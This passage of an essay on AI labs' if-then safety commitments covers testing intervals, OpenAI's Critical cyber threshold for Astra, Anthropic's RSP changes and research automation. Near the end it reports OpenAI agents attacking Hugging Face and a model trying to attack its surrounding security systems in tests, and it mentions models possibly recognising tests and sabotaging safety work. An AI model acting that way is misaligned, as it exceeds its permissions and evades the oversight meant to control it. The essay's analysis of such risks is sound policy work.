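
With invented growth rates, this gives:

| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow sixfold | Time left, testing every 3 months | Time left, testing every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
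| A hundredfold a year | 4.7 months | 1.7 months | none (1.3 months too late) |

In the second row, the company progresses twice as fast as before. It loses far more than half of its preparation time, because the margin shrinks while the gap between tests stays the same. With six months between tests, the model becomes dangerous before the next test. Testing at every fourfold increase would catch the model before then, but would leave only about a month to prepare.

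METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 is close to this example. A company can test more often if it knows its progress is speeding up, but it may not notice. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted in a filing for its share sale that it had not always noticed a large acceleration immediately and might miss one again. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration". A margin based on that report would therefore have been too small.

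### When a company can't rule it out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI announced extra safeguards. The next month it treated a new agent as High, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 in May.

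By the end of 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity as well. A model at that level can break into well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the systems' makers, or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

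Under the simplest if-then commitment, safeguards start when tests show that a model has the ability. Under OpenAI's approach, they start when tests can no longer show that the model lacks it. The second rule makes sense when going without needed safeguards would be much more harmful than adding unneeded ones. Suppose unneeded safeguards cost $10 million, and going without needed ones would cost $1 billion. The safeguards are then worth having once there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, so a company that waits for proof will add them far too late.

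OpenAI spent the next 25 days gathering evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" systems and the published examples cover only a few, so the decision still involved some judgement.

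On 7 August, OpenAI acted on doubt without waiting for proof. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did with tools. If it had waited, Astra would have kept running under the old controls until September.

The rule also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. And once a model gets full marks on every test of an ability, nobody can use those tests to rule the ability out. By February 2026, according to METR, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the limit of most of Anthropic's tests for working autonomously. Anthropic instead relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's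 review (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Without harder tests, a company has to choose between relying on opinion and treating every new model as dangerous.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes several overlapping pauses. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped work in which frontier models in its research clusters could execute code or reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Some of the resumed work is now monitored, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power it uses.

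These pauses show that a leading developer can slow down on its own, at least for a few weeks. But it's hard to say how much the Critical threshold contributed. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the doubts about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and it dates the two-week pause to the break-in. A company with the same policy and no embarrassing incident might have paused less. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

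Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under it, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards for the next level of capability weren't ready in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, no longer contains that pledge.

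According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that some of its promises make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind less careful rivals. It now presents some of the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place and that it added regular reports on overall risk.

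The argument about rivals is serious, but the rivals already existed when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by the person who led the rewrite, says that the policy had always allowed revisions and had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It also concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

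In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had defended such revisions in advance. He compared early commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases, tries out and improves. He preferred flawed commitments now because waiting for mature research on AI risk could take decades. That is a good reason to correct a badly designed test but a weaker one for removing the pledge to pause, because a company that can drop a promise when competition makes it hard to keep hasn't restrained itself very much. The risk reports have still had some value, since they gave METR something specific to examine and criticise.

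### Twenty-six per cent of the work

Of the thresholds companies test for, automating AI research is the closest to general capability. A system that could do all of this research would have to plan long projects, notice its own mistakes and choose what to try next. The threshold also matters for safety. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents, which would leave people less able to spot accidents or misaligned behaviour. The agents might also sabotage safety work.

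Anthropic has already delegated a lot of work to AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time. Automated systems check every action and flag roughly 100,000 records a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person.

To track the change, the company created the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the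 figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and that none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic's policy instead sets a threshold for speed, which a company crosses when AI's help with research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September, the month Anthropic published the 26%, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

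The two numbers measure different things, so they can move apart. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the pace would rise to only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times the old one.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic reached this limit because Claude wrote code faster than people could review it.

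The work that Claude doesn't lead can speed up too. Suppose the 26% goes ten times as fast, the 64% at AL3 goes one and a half times as fast, and the remaining 10% doesn't change. The total time falls to 0.026 + 0.427 + 0.1 = 0.553 of what it was, so the work as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. The shares come from Anthropic, but the speedups are hypothetical. The example also treats a share of the work as a share of the time, which may be wrong.

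Other measures from inside the company differ even more. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

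| Measure at Anthropic | Latest value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Automation index | 26% | Research and development work that Claude leads |
| Merged code | 8 times | Code per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| Self-rated productivity | 12 times | Staff estimates of their own output with AI |
| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times | Progress in the models themselves, compared with before October 2025 |

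Only the last row is close to what the threshold covers, and it is inconclusive. A doubling is well within METR's margin of error, and only the part of the acceleration that AI caused counts towards the threshold. In the spring, Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration also ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on which model it treated as the start of the faster trend.

### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

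METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that the threshold had already been crossed.

Anthropic reached its own decision five days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the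 research is going and the second is about a single model.

Anthropic declared a threshold met because it expects to cross it, which goes a step beyond failing to rule something out. That is sensible when progress is accelerating, because a company that waits for a measured doubling will start its safeguards late. But if-then commitments were supposed to let people prepare without forecasting, and here the trigger is a forecast. It is still easier than forecasting a date for AGI, because it covers a shorter period and concerns a quantity that Anthropic can measure afterwards.

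Outsiders did not yet know everything that would follow. The earlier filing said that Anthropic didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering policy changes to keep people in control. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish promising to publish "new steps" on safety and security in the coming weeks. In Karnofsky's formula, the company names the safeguards before it crosses the threshold so that it doesn't have to debate them under pressure.

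### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments face the same problem with less information. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio writes for them, calls this the evidence dilemma. If governments act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for good evidence, they may leave people exposed to a danger that has already arrived. The 2026 edition still treats the dilemma as unsolved, because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks builds up slowly. It also notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

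If-then rules avoid part of the dilemma, since a government can write a rule early and have its restrictions take effect only once the condition is met. Transformer describes a proposal by a group of prominent researchers for a "blueprint" that would match possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policies to consider in response. But someone still has to detect the capability in time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. A government without access to that evidence might learn that the condition had been met only when the company chose to announce it.

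The IFP, an American think tank, proposes an if-then rule for automated AI research that aims to make responding cheaper. If a company's automated research passes a threshold for severe risk, policy would give the company incentives to move computing power and staff into customer applications or into making further automation safer. This would move a lot of resources, given that Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety in one sample week in July. A company might resist this rule less than it would a full pause, because its data centres could stay busy and earn money, but it would still worry about a rival that didn't have to comply.

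### Dangers missing from the list

Companies can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. By November, METR thought roughly this had happened, with people still directing the work.

The Hugging Face break-in exposes another gap, because OpenAI's cyber thresholds measure what a model can do but not its readiness to do it without permission. That readiness mattered just as much as ability when OpenAI's agents carried out the attack in July, before the company had placed any model at Critical. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed,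 tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra is the more dangerous of the two by the capability threshold, but it behaved much better in this test. The comparison comes from OpenAI, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

Karnofsky would reply that companies should expect such gaps and keep revising their lists. They can also adopt safeguards that don't depend on naming the danger. Since the break-in, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. That could catch misbehaviour nobody has listed, if the monitor flags it as suspicious. But OpenAI widened its monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company, and it could do so because the damage was limited. Revising the list afterwards is much less useful against a danger that does irreversible harm the first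 time it appears.
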